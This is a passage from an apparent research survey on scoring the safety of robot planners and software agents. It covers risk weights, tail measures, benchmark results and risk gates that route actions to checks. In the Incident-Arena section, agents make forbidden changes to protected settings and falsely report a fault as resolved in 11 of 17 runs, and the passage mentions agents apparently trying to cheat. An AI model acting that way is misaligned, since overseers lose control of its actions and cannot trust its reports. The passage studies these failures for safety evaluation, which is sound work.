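Rabanser and colleagues measure how often violations occur separately from how serious they are. Their compliance score is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. Their harm-severity score covers only the tasks with a violation. Each of these tasks takes the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. Higher is better for both scores, and together they give the risk:

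risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 20 of 100 tasks. Its compliance is 0.80 and its harm severity is 0.75, so its risk is (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05. A second agent commits a high-severity violation in 5 of 100 tasks. Its compliance is 0.95 and its harm severity is 0, so its risk is (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0) = 0.05. The two agents have the same risk score, but few people would consider twenty rounding errors and five leaks of customers' data equally bad.

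The harm-severity score is also misleading on its own. Suppose an agent commits eight low-severity violations and two high-severity ones in 100 tasks. The average weight is 0.4 and the harm-severity score is 0.6. If the developers eliminate the eight minor violations, the average weight rises to 1 and the harm-severity score drops to 0, although the agent has become safer. Risk correctly falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Since only the worst violation in a task counts, a second serious one in the same task doesn't change any of these figures.

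Some scales combine likelihood and severity in each individual score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) rates an agent's actions from 0, for likely severe harm, to 3, for almost no chance of harm. Likely mild harm and possible severe harm both score 1, so a reader can't tell them apart from the score alone. It is better to record likelihood and severity separately and combine them later.

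### Tail measures

An average can also conceal a few very bad runs. Tail measures describe only the worst part of the results. The value at risk at the 95 percent level is the lowest harm rating that at least 95 percent of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in the worst 5 percent of runs. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) gives the general formula for a level q, where VaR(u) is the value at risk at level u:

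CVaR(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from q to 1

Suppose two robots each make 100 runs:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with harm of 0 | 80 | 89 |
| Runs with harm of 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Runs with harm of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Average harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, 95% | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The average and the value at risk are the same for both robots. CVaR differs because it averages the worst five runs, which for Robot B include the one with a harm of 10, giving (10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.8. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), which uses CVaR to select heuristics written by language models, makes the same argument against percentiles, since a percentile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the outcomes in it are. The paper applies CVaR to paired differences from a baseline. For the household robot, that would mean running the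 old and new versions on the same tasks and averaging the differences in harm over the 5 percent of tasks where the new version did worst relative to the old one.

Definitions of CVaR vary slightly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) scores reward instead of harm, so its worst cases are at the bottom of the scale, and a level of 0.05 there corresponds to 0.95 here. Some papers average every run at or above the value at risk, which can include far more than 5 percent of runs when ratings are whole numbers. For Robot B, this method would include all 11 harmful runs and give a CVaR of 1.8 instead of 2.8. Published CVaR figures should therefore include the formula used.

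Whether CVaR reflects a change also depends on the level chosen. In the 1,000-task example, suppose each high-risk failure causes a harm of 10, each low-risk failure a harm of 1, and each success none. CVaR at the 95 percent level is the average harm of the worst 50 runs, which rises from 4.6 before the change to 8.2 after it. CVaR at the 99 percent level covers only the worst 10 runs. These are all high-risk failures both before and after the change, so it stays at 10 even though the number of high-risk failures doubles.

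Measurements so far give only modest support for using tail scores. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, calculated CVaR for 11 chat models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and argue that averages hide large differences in the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). Otherwise, the average and CVaR rank the 11 models in the same order, and the researchers note that some closely ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. The models were only answering questions, so the pattern may be different for agents that act.

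Tail scores need many runs. CVaR at the 95 percent level uses about 45 of those 901 prompts, but in a robot test with 20 runs it would use only one. Like other harm scores, CVaR can also be low because the model refused or deflected the question, as Abhishek and colleagues warn.

### Disputes about weights

One objection to all these scores is that their weights are arbitrary, since nobody has measured how many spilled cups are as bad as a cut hand. Researchers often admit this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes its severity ratings as its authors' illustrative judgements, which no one has validated empirically. The paper does state its criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomous the agent was, and whether someone could notice the problem in time. Sun also acknowledges that nobody has calibrated SQBench's penalties against real incidents.

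The published scales also differ in the ratio of their heaviest weight to their lightest. The ratio is four in the scale of Rabanser and colleagues, five in SQBench, and ten in the scale that *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes for the tools available to financial agents. With these ratios, risk-weighted failure in the 1,000-task example would rise by 23, 29 and 47 percent, respectively. Any weight above 1 would produce an increase, so all three scales show that the robot has become more dangerous.

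The choice is harder when an update prevents many minor failures but causes some serious ones. Suppose a new version of the robot prevents 100 low-risk failures but adds 20 high-risk ones. The old and new versions have equal scores if a high-risk failure counts 100/20 = 5 times as much as a low-risk one, and the update improves the score only if the ratio is lower than that. Developers can publish this break-even ratio, along with scores for a range of weights. Hospitals and warehouses can then decide for themselves whether a high-risk failure is more than five times as bad as a low-risk one.

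Sun tested how sensitive SQBench's rankings are to the weights on its three groups of tasks, but not to the risk penalties. The top model stayed the same under all four alternative weightings, but the order in the middle of the ranking changed. Different risk penalties could change the performance scores but not the strict pass rates, because a run with any penalty fails.

Fixing the weights in advance prevents developers from choosing weights that favour the version they want to release, though it does not make the weights correct. Narayanan and Nagaraj classify tools before an agent uses them. A tool that only reads internal data has a weight of 0.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade, has a weight of 5. A separate score rates the greatest harm an agent could cause. The head of the business line sets this score, and the chief risk officer must approve it.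 At a household-robot company, someone outside the team that builds the planner could give that approval.

#### Many small harms against one grave harm

Adding up weights lets many small harms outweigh one grave harm. If a knife injury has a weight of 10 and a spilled drink has a weight of 1, a robot that prevents eleven spills but causes one extra knife injury improves its score. Some people will accept that trade if the injury's weight is high enough, while others will reject it at any weight.

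Narayanan and Nagaraj ran into a similar difficulty, which they call the dominance problem, when scoring whole agents for potential harm. One agent in their simulation could only read logs and documents, but it had 60 tools for doing so. Adding 0.5 per tool to its other score of 2 gave 32, more than an agent that values collateral scores under the same formula. They capped the tool total at 20 and weighted it less than the agent's impact and autonomy, which lowered the score to 9.2 and put the agent in the lowest of three tiers.

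A developer could cap the contribution of minor failures in the same way, but once a robot reached the cap, further minor failures would add nothing to its score. Narayanan and Nagaraj set their cap for a simulation of 17 agents and say that one for a real system would need calibration against operational data. Reporting each risk class separately avoids this trade-off, but it leaves the reader to decide which version is better overall.

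#### Who judges the severity

Many of these scores depend on a language model to judge how severe a violation was. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was old compared with the agents it judged, and list this as a limitation. They told it to rate severity from 0 to 10, with exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, or "high". But the conversion to weights treats ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so such a leak counts half as much as a deleted database. The errors the judge rates also include failing to complete the task, so the scores could mix harm with unfinished work.

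Using several judges can help, but it requires a rule for combining their ratings. Abhishek and colleagues used three models and a formula that gives extra weight to the most severe rating. If the judges rate an answer 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37 and their formula gives about 0.69. This protects against two judges missing a real harm, but also gives a single false alarm more influence. The judges partly overlapped with the models under test, so the researchers describe all their scores as conditional on the choice of judges.

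A program can sometimes decide whether harm occurred. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents this way, with one set of checks for the task and another for unintended harm. Such checks give the same result every time, but they can find only the harms their designers anticipated. *SABER* combines records of workspace changes with a model judge for harm that arises from several steps together. For the household robot, a force sensor could record that the arm struck someone, and a table written before the test could supply the risk weight. The judge would then rate only the events that the table does not cover.

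#### Limits for the worst class

Developers can also refuse to let gains elsewhere offset the worst harms. They set a maximum failure rate for the highest-risk tasks and compare success rates only among versions that stay below it. In the 1,000-task example, a 15 percent limit on the high-risk failure rate would admit the old version, at 10 percent, and exclude the new one, at 20 percent, without any weights. Abhishek and colleagues propose the same kind of rule for CVaR, excluding any model above a ceiling regardless of its average. Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening of their safety scores as a breach of a hard constraint.

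Aviation has long set stricter limits on more severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe how certification sorts failures into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

Even far looser limits take a lot of testing to verify. If the household robot completes 200 high-risk tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is still about 1.5 percent. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 high-risk tasks without a failure.

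## Benchmark evidence that planners succeed and still cause harm

Several benchmarks now judge each plan or run separately against its goal and a set of safety conditions. In all of them, some agents often reach the goal but break a safety condition on the way. Agents with nearly equal success rates can also differ widely in how safely they succeed.

### Valid plans that are dangerous

Zhang, Qu and colleagues introduced DESPITE, the largest of these benchmarks with 12,279 tasks, in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026). In one example, someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. A robot that leaves the knife on the table and one that shuts it in a drawer have both followed the instruction, but only the second has kept the knife away from the child.

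The tasks use the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation that lists the objects, the available actions, what must be true before each action and what changes after it. The planner's input includes the fact that a child is near the table, but omits the rule that adds to a danger counter if the robot puts the knife there while the child is near. A program then steps through the plan. The plan is valid if each action is possible when the program reaches it and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is safe if the counter is still at zero. The benchmark doesn't simulate the robot's motion, so it tests the planner but not the controller.

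Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models on a hard subset of 1,044 tasks. Five models produced valid plans on more than 90 percent of them:

| Model | Valid plans | Valid but dangerous | Safe share of valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 18.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.6% | 26.2% | 73.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 28.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 43.0% | 56.7% |
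| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to give a valid plan on only 0.4 percent of the tasks (about 4), but gave a valid but dangerous plan on about 295. The paper's main text puts its dangerous plans at 28.7 percent, which appears to include the 0.4 percent with no valid plan. It ranks first of the 23 planners on valid plans alone, and DeepSeek's model, 0.3 points behind, produced about 1.5 times as many dangerous plans.

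These percentages count every failed plan equally, however severe the danger. One failed plan adds salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is, and another interrupts a church service to make a delivery. Both count as much as a plan that leaves a knife within a child's reach. The notation allows dangers to differ in severity, but DESPITE fails a plan for any danger, so its scores are not risk-weighted failure rates.

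#### Safety intention

This scoring never counts a plan as safe if it cannot be carried out, even if its steps would have avoided the danger. Zhang and colleagues added a measure called safety intention to separate poor planning from poor awareness of danger. Before each action, the checker changes the state to make the action possible, then applies all its effects, including any danger. It skips actions that do not exist in the task. The plan passes if the danger counter ends at zero, whether or not the plan would have worked.

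Suppose a plan puts the knife in the drawer but omits the step of opening the drawer. The ordinary check rejects the plan as invalid. The safety-intention check adds the missing step, continues, finds no danger and passes the plan. If the plan instead puts the knife on the table but omits the step of moving the robot there, the safety-intention check adds that step, finds that the knife ends up near the child, and fails the plan.

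Across 110,001 model-task pairs, the researchers found no valid plan on which the safety intention score disagreed with the ordinary safety verdict. This is weak support for the score, because a valid plan needs no help from the checker and the two verdicts should match automatically. Their inspection of 50 sampled plans is more useful, because people judged whether the model had tried to avoid the danger and agreed with the score every time.

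The safety intention measure probably overstates how safe weak planners are. An empty plan would pass because it triggers nothing, and so would a muddled plan that happens to leave out the dangerous step. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, passed on safety intention in 52.0 percent of tasks, but only 41.2 percent of its valid plans were safe. The tasks it could solve may also have been more dangerous than the rest, which could explain some of the gap. For models that nearly always produce valid plans, the two figures are almost the same.

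#### Which dangers planners miss

In a typical DESPITE task, the plan takes about five actions, and the safe plan takes one more than the dangerous plan. Across all 12,279 tasks, longer plans were much harder to get right but only slightly harder to make safe. Tasks whose safe plan needed extra actions were harder to make safe but no harder to complete. A developer therefore cannot identify the dangerous tasks by plan length.

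Planners also missed social dangers, such as breaches of privacy, more often than physical ones. On the hard subset, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort produced safe plans for 86.9 percent of tasks with physical dangers and 63.5 percent of those with social dangers. The social tasks had shorter plans on average, so planning difficulty does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that physical dangers are easier to observe. For example, a sensor can detect a spill, but the planner has to infer that a conversation is private.

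Damage to surrounding objects was another weak point. Seven models attempted every task in the full benchmark, and at least one of them produced an unsafe plan for 74.1 percent of the tasks that endangered surrounding objects or the environment, compared with 65.2 percent of the tasks that endangered people.

#### Adding irrelevant actions

Most DESPITE tasks list few actions beyond those the goal requires, whereas a real household robot would have dozens of skills to choose from. The researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, without changing what was dangerous. Averaged over seven models, the share of valid plans fell by 15.0 percentage points and the share of safe plans by 18.6 points.

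GPT-5-mini, a smaller model outside the main group of 23, still produced valid plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points and its safety intention by 24.4. A developer who tracked only valid plans would have missed this decline. If fewer than 22.9 percent of the model's plans were dangerous initially, the number of dangerous plans more than doubled.

This is close to the pattern in the 1,000-task example, but it compares one model under two descriptions of the same tasks instead of two versions of an agent. The sample is also small, with only 50 tasks, so 22.9 points is about 11 tasks.

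### Success and danger in the same run

A plan that looks valid on paper can still fail in a kitchen. *BeSafe-Bench* therefore runs its agents in working simulators. It has 1,312 tasks on websites, on Android phones, in household planning and in the control of a robot arm, and tested 13 agents. In household planning, a vision-language model chooses skills such as "open" or "wipe", and the simulator carries them out. Three of the five models tested there had these results:

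| Model | Succeeded safely | Succeeded unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 26.1% | 31.7% | 5.0% | 37.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 19.9% | 35.4% | 16.2% | 28.6% |

GPT-5 reached the goal most often, in 65.8 percent of its runs, but 62 percent of those successes were unsafe. Qwen's success rate was 8 percentage points lower, but it had about as many safe successes. The percentages fit 161 runs per model, which gives 42 safe successes for Qwen and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead in success rate therefore came entirely from unsafe runs.

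RoboBrain, a model built for robots, was safe in 36.0 percent of its runs, compared with 30.4 percent for GPT-5. The paper credits it with stronger safety awareness on that basis, but the table shows that RoboBrain had fewer safe successes than GPT-5 and about three times as many safe failures. Some of those failures may have been safe only because RoboBrain never reached the danger.

In the other settings, results varied with the type of task. OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-arm model, had the benchmark's highest rate of safe success, at 35.2 percent, but it also succeeded unsafely in 21.7 percent of its runs. On websites, GPT-5 succeeded in 24.6 percent of tasks, and about three in five of those successes were unsafe. It failed unsafely in another 60 percent of tasks, so unsafe failures were more common there than unsafe successes.

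#### An easier grasp and a worse result

Making a task physically easier can raise success while lowering safety. *ResponsibleRobotBench* has 23 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Ten contain a hazard that the robot can deal with before finishing the job, eight contain no hazard, and five involve a harmful request that the robot should refuse. In the plant-watering task, the robot has to move a power strip away before it pours. It grips the watering can by a side handle in the harder version and by a top handle in the easier one.

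With GPT-4o mini as the planner and the power strip nearby, 100 runs of each version gave these results:

| | Harder grasp | Easier grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Plant watered | 64 | 100 |
| Plant watered safely | 36 | 0 |
| Plant watered unsafely | 28 | 100 |

The success rate rose by 36 points, but unsafe successes more than tripled. The fall in safe success is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from about 27 to 46 points. Without the power strip, every model watered the plant safely in all 100 runs with the easier grasp, so the difference was due to the power strip.

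Other planners responded differently to the easier grasp. GPT-4o's success and safe success rates both rose, the latter to 73 percent. Qwen 72B's success rate rose by 22 points, while its safe success rate appeared to fall by 11 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both watered the plant in every run with the easier grasp, so their success rates alone would not show that GPT-4o did so safely in 73 percent of runs and GPT-4o mini never did.

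A planner can recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. In a text-only test with the harder grasp, GPT-4o mini labelled the scene an electrical hazard in all 100 runs. In 52 of them, its first plan told the robot to put the power strip somewhere else but omitted the step of picking it up. All 52 of those runs ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot went on to water the plant.

These runs are the clearest measured case of success rising while safety falls sharply, but they involve only one planner and one task, and they change the task while keeping the agent the same. A robot with a better gripper might show a similar result, but the experiment did not test that. All five planners are also now old.

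### Safety steps in the wrong order

*ResponsibleRobotBench* scores safety by the final state, so a robot that poured the water before moving the power strip could count as safe. *IS-Bench* checks the order of the steps. In its example, a robot has to put an apple on a plate, takes the plate out of a cupboard, and finds that it is stained. If the robot wipes the plate only after putting the apple on it, the plate is clean in the final state, but the apple has already touched the dirt.

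The benchmark has 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks. Each safety condition is attached to a risky action. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the action, such as moving an oil bottle before lighting the stove, and the rest after it, such as turning the stove off after cooking. A run is a safe success only if the robot reaches the goal and meets every condition that its own actions triggered.

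The vision-language models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, each succeeded safely in fewer than 40 percent of scenarios. *IS-Bench* attributes this mainly to the models' failure to notice risks. Some risks, like the stain on the plate, become visible only as the robot works, so a planner that settles every step in advance would miss them.

*BeSafe-Bench* applied the same kind of analysis to newer models. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct met 74.0 percent of the conditions that applied at the end of a task but only 9.1 percent of those that applied during it. GPT-5 met 44.9 and 49.0 percent, respectively. A test that checked only the final state would have ranked Qwen well ahead on safety. The samples are small, however, as the during-task percentages are consistent with 4 out of 44 for Qwen and 24 out of 49 for GPT-5.

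The two benchmarks are not fully independent. *BeSafe-Bench* took its household interface and risk definitions from *IS-Bench*, and both run in the same simulator. If those definitions are too strict, both sets of safety scores will be too low.

### Repairs to live software

Software agents can also fix the visible problem and leave a hidden one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in which a business application has broken down. The application runs on a real cluster of linked services while simulated users send it requests. The agent has an hour to find and repair the fault.

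After the repair, a program applies two tests, which the researchers call gates, and a trial must pass both. Unlike a risk gate, which screens actions in advance, these gates judge finished work. The outcome test measures whether the service is fast and reliable again while requests keep arriving. The safety test restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change and left protected data intact.

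Ten models made 3,000 trials in all. The published table crosses the two verdicts but does not label which one comes first in each column. If the outcome comes first, as in the table's title, the totals are:

| | Safety test passed | Safety test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome test failed | 246 | 625 |

On this reading, agents restored the service in 2,129 trials and failed the safety test in 990 of those, or 46 percent. In one task, where users cannot send messages, agents restored the service in all 150 trials but failed the safety test in 135.

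The maintenance tasks support this reading. Fu and colleagues report 145 safety failures in which the agent had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. Three tasks involve this job. If the safety verdict came first, the table would contain only 26 safety failures across all three, far fewer than the 145 reported. However, the text gives 340 trials that failed only on outcome, compared with 246 in the table, which counts against this reading. The total number of failures also differs, at 1,948 in the text and 1,861 in the table. The reading is therefore likely but not certain, and the 46 percent is best treated as approximate.

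Many of these safety failures are also milder than an injury. In 782 failed trials, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the job finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In a real company this would be a latent failure, because the service would look healthy until the fault returned. In 448 failed trials, some of them among the 782, the agent changed something it had no permission to change, including protected database settings in 51 trials.

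Agents may report a temporary repair as a success. In a separate experiment, the researchers reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved because a test had succeeded just before the fault returned. The outcome test rejected all 11.

### Tasks built to contain a danger

None of these figures estimates how often a planner would cause harm in a real home or company, because the researchers built or chose the tasks to contain a danger or a fault. The benchmarks also don't measure how often real requests involve a hazard. If, hypothetically, 1 in 100 household requests involved a serious hazard and a planner mishandled 28 percent of those, it would do something dangerous in about 0.3 percent of all requests.

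The task selection makes the problem worse. Some DESPITE tasks come from records of injuries treated in American emergency departments, so the hazards are realistic, but every record describes an occasion when something went wrong. The hard subset then keeps tasks that were difficult for a panel of seven models. Even on a random sample of 100 easier tasks, two large models outside the main group, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Mistral-Large, produced safe plans for only 60 and 64 percent.

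Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on failure rates in real use, because a planner that misses dangers in a complete written description is unlikely to do better with a camera. This is reasonable for scenes that contain a danger, but the bound does not hold for requests in general, since most are probably harmless. A working robot may also have other safeguards.

Simulated hazards are also simpler than real ones. *ResponsibleRobotBench* does not simulate electric shocks or burns. Its watering task counts as unsafe if the power strip ends up outside the safe area, whether or not any water reaches it. Its real-robot demonstrations used a disconnected power strip and a prop knife. The scores therefore measure whether a robot left a dangerous situation in place, and are weak evidence of how often or how badly someone would get hurt.

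#### Language models as authors and judges

Language models helped to write several of the benchmarks. In *BeSafe-Bench*, GPT-5 rewrote ordinary tasks so that they might lead an agent into danger, judged some of the results and was one of the agents tested. This could help or hurt its score. The score might rise, for example, if GPT-5 wrote dangers that it recognises easily or judged its own style of action leniently. The household results depend less on its judgement, because rules about the positions and states of objects decide most of them.

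DESPITE uses no judge for its scores, but a DeepSeek model wrote the tasks and decided what counted as dangerous in each. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6 percent of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. For tasks based on a database of social norms, they rejected 55.1 percent, which suggests that people and the model often disagreed about social dangers. The weaker results on these dangers may partly reflect debatable labels.

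Fu and colleagues did not use a language model to decide whether agents passed, but they separately asked four models to look for signs that agents had tried to cheat. On the same 2,272 trials, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3 percent. If these had been safety scores, the choice of judge would have mattered more than most differences between agents.

#### No comparison with a gate

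These benchmarks can show that success and safety diverge, and for which planners, but they do not measure the effect of a risk gate. DESPITE tests language models on their own, and Zhang and colleagues note that systems with an external checker may behave differently. A gate would have to catch the valid but dangerous plans in DESPITE, which raise no error and achieve the goal, and so would pass a check for whether the plan works. Whether it would stop them depends on how well it recognises danger from the same description that the planner misread.

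### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

More capable planners produce more safe plans, but up to a point they also produce more dangerous plans that can be carried out, because they make fewer planning mistakes. On the DESPITE benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B produced dangerous plans that could be carried out on 0.5 percent of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-405B, with more than 100 times as many parameters, did so on 30.9 percent.

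Extra reasoning had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp:

| | Without extra reasoning | With extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and safe | 19.0% | 56.3% |
| Valid but dangerous | 32.4% | 43.0% |
| No valid plan | 48.6% | 0.7% |

The model with extra reasoning does much better on every measure of success, and a larger share of its valid plans are safe. But a robot that carried out all of those valid plans would do something dangerous more often, because the model produces more of them. The number of dangerous plans can fall only once the number of valid plans is near its ceiling and awareness improves further, as with GPT-5's 18.5 percent.

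Model size alone did little to improve safety awareness. Among the 18 open-source models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 26.8-point increase in valid plans but only a 4.5-point increase in safety intention. The real improvement in awareness may be somewhat larger, because safety intention probably overstates the awareness of the weakest planners. Zhang and colleagues extrapolate that an open-source model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best score. That figure is too far beyond the data to be a forecast, but it suggests that size was not the main reason for GPT-5's lead.

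Only GPT-5 at high effort and the two Gemini models scored above 70 percent on safety intention. All three are proprietary models that reason before answering, but neither property was enough by itself. The proprietary GPT-5.1 scored 54.5 percent when run without reasoning, and open-source reasoning models scored below 57 percent. The researchers suspect that training made the difference, but the companies' published descriptions of it are too vague to show how. The newer Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's valid plans were safe slightly less often than Gemini-2.5-Pro's, though the difference was well within chance.

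The models in DESPITE date from November 2025 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about the strongest planners of late 2026. Fu and colleagues tested current models, but only on software, with 300 trials per model. Based on their breakdown of failures, the agent failed mainly because it made a forbidden change in about 64 trials with Claude Opus 5, about 32 with its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, and about 11 with GPT-6 Astra. But these counts leave out trials in which the agent never declared the job finished, and Astra had about 40 of those.

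This decline agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer software agents break fewer rules. But the gap had not closed. GPT-6 Astra passed both tests in 59 percent of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54 percent. More reasoning also made little difference. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

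## How a risk gate decides which actions need a safer check

A risk gate sits between the planner's proposal and the movement or command that would carry it out. If the household robot's planner proposes handing a knife to someone at the table, the gate saves the proposal unchanged, then estimates p, the probability that the action goes wrong, and c, the consequence if it does. It also looks up whether anyone could undo the result. It uses this information to choose a route, such as running the action, testing it in a simulator or asking a person. Afterwards, the gate records the estimates, the route and the outcome so that developers can check how accurate the estimates were.

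### When a check is worth its cost

If the robot runs the action directly, the expected harm is p × c. A check that removes a share e of the errors cuts this to (1 − e) × p × c, but the check has a cost of its own, k. Checking is the better choice when

(1 − e) × p × c + k < p × c

Rearranging this gives the routing rule:

e × p × c > k

The left-hand side is the harm that the check prevents on average. Suppose a check removes 80 percent of errors and costs 0.01, on a scale where the worst consequence is 1. The table applies the rule to two invented actions and compares it with a confidence gate that checks any action with p above 0.2:

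| | Hand over a knife | Put a plastic cup on a crowded shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error, p | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Consequence, c | 1 | 0.01 |
| Harm the check prevents | 0.04 | 0.0024 |
| Cost of the check | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Risk gate | Check | Run |
| Confidence gate | Run | Check |

Each gate runs one check, but on a different action. The expected harm plus the penalty for checking is 0.061 with the confidence gate and 0.023 with the risk gate.

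The rule puts harm and cost on the same scale, so the developer has to decide how many checks a prevented injury is worth. A cost of 0.01 means the developer would accept 100 checks to prevent one failure of the worst kind. At that cost, this check is worth running on any action with a risk above 0.0125, which for the knife means a probability of error above 1.25 percent.

The quality of the check matters as much as the risk. In the blocks experiment, GPT-4 caught only about 16 percent of the invalid plans. When the robot hands over the knife, a check that weak would prevent only 0.008 of expected harm. That is too little to justify the check, so the rule would let the action run. The action would still be just as risky, so the developer needs a better check or a rule that stops the robot from handing over knives at all.

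Wrongly rejecting sound actions also adds to the cost of a check. If the check rejects 5 percent of them and each lost action costs 0.02, the cost of checking the knife rises by 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.001. This doesn't change the decision here, but it could for an action that is only just worth checking.

In some gates, "risk" means something closer to uncertainty. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, score each instruction for ambiguity, for objects missing from the robot's map, and for contradictions such as a refrigerator in the bedroom. They state that their benchmark covers these faults and not physical danger. A dangerous instruction, such as carrying a carving knife to a cot, would score zero on all three if the robot's map contained one of each object.

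### Estimating the probability of error

A planner's confidence score is rarely a usable probability, so developers calibrate it by comparing past scores with actual outcomes. If the planner gave each of 50 actions a 5 percent chance of failure and 10 of them failed, the calibrated probability of failure for such actions is 20 percent.

In *CASEL* (Consequence-Aware Selective Execution Layer), Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for software agents that call tools. They calibrate its predictions with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed failure rates using a step function that never decreases. In their simulation, this cut the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates by 94.5 percent. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, fell by only 9.3 percent. Isotonic regression never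 reverses the order of two actions, so it corrects the size of the probabilities but does little to improve how well they identify the actions that will fail.

A confidence gate that always checks the least certain tenth of actions only needs the robot's estimated failure probabilities to rank the actions correctly. A risk gate multiplies each probability, p, by the severity of the failure, c, so the probabilities themselves must also be accurate. If they are all half what they should be, the confidence gate still checks the same actions, but a risk gate with a fixed threshold lets some dangerous ones through.

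Failure probabilities are hardest to estimate for grave actions, because developers have few failures to learn from. After 200 knife handovers without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is still about 1.5 percent, which is above the 1.25 percent at which a check becomes worthwhile. For grave actions, using the upper bound in the rule is therefore safer than using the best estimate, which would be close to zero in this example.

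The gate's choices also distort the record of outcomes. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system observes outcomes only for the contributions it uses or checks. If the gate blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have failed, and if an unchecked action leaves a hidden fault, the record may show a success. They suggest continuing to check a random sample and weighting each result by the inverse of its probability of being selected. If the robot randomly checks one in 20 of its low-risk actions, each error it finds represents about 20. An estimate also applies only to the model and machine that produced it, so developers have to test again after an update.

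### Estimating the consequence

For software, a gate can estimate much of the consequence from the tool and its settings. CASEL starts with a fixed severity for each tool, based on auditable facts such as whether it can write data or move money. It multiplies this by a factor for scope, such as the number of records or amount of money, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if a deletion tool had a base severity of 0.2, deleting one temporary record with a scope factor of 0.5 would score 0.1, and deleting a customer table with a factor of 4 would score 0.8.

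*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating software agents, divides the question further into five ratings: how severe the direct harm is, how many people or systems the action touches, how many others depend on them, whether anyone could stop the action in time, and whether the result is reversible. Separating direct reach from dependency avoids counting the same harm twice. For example, an email to all employees touches many people directly, while a change to the company's login server touches one component that everyone depends on. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, calculates risk more coarsely, as probability times impact times exposure.

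If a gate averages several scores, low ones can hide one that is dangerously high. In the gate built by Sobczak and colleagues, for example, an instruction to visit an object that does not exist scores 0.9 for the missing object and 0 for the other faults. The weighted sum is 0.36, so the robot would only ask for clarification. They therefore added a rule that the robot rejects any instruction with a missing-object score above 0.8, whatever the sum. A household robot could use the same kind of limit to trigger a check on every movement of a blade near a person.

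#### Planning for a dropped object

The consequence of a robot's error also depends on where the robot is when it happens. *Failing Gracefully*, an anonymous and undated paper hosted by George Mason University, assumes that failures will happen and examines what they would affect. In its example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway holds it on the side away from a person, so that a dropped bottle is less likely to burn them.

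The method considers the robot's body, the object it carries and anything inside that object. For each of these, and for each person or thing nearby, it multiplies the probability that a failure would lead to harmful contact by the severity of that contact. The planner adds up these products along each path it considers and looks for the path with the lowest total of movement cost and predicted harm.

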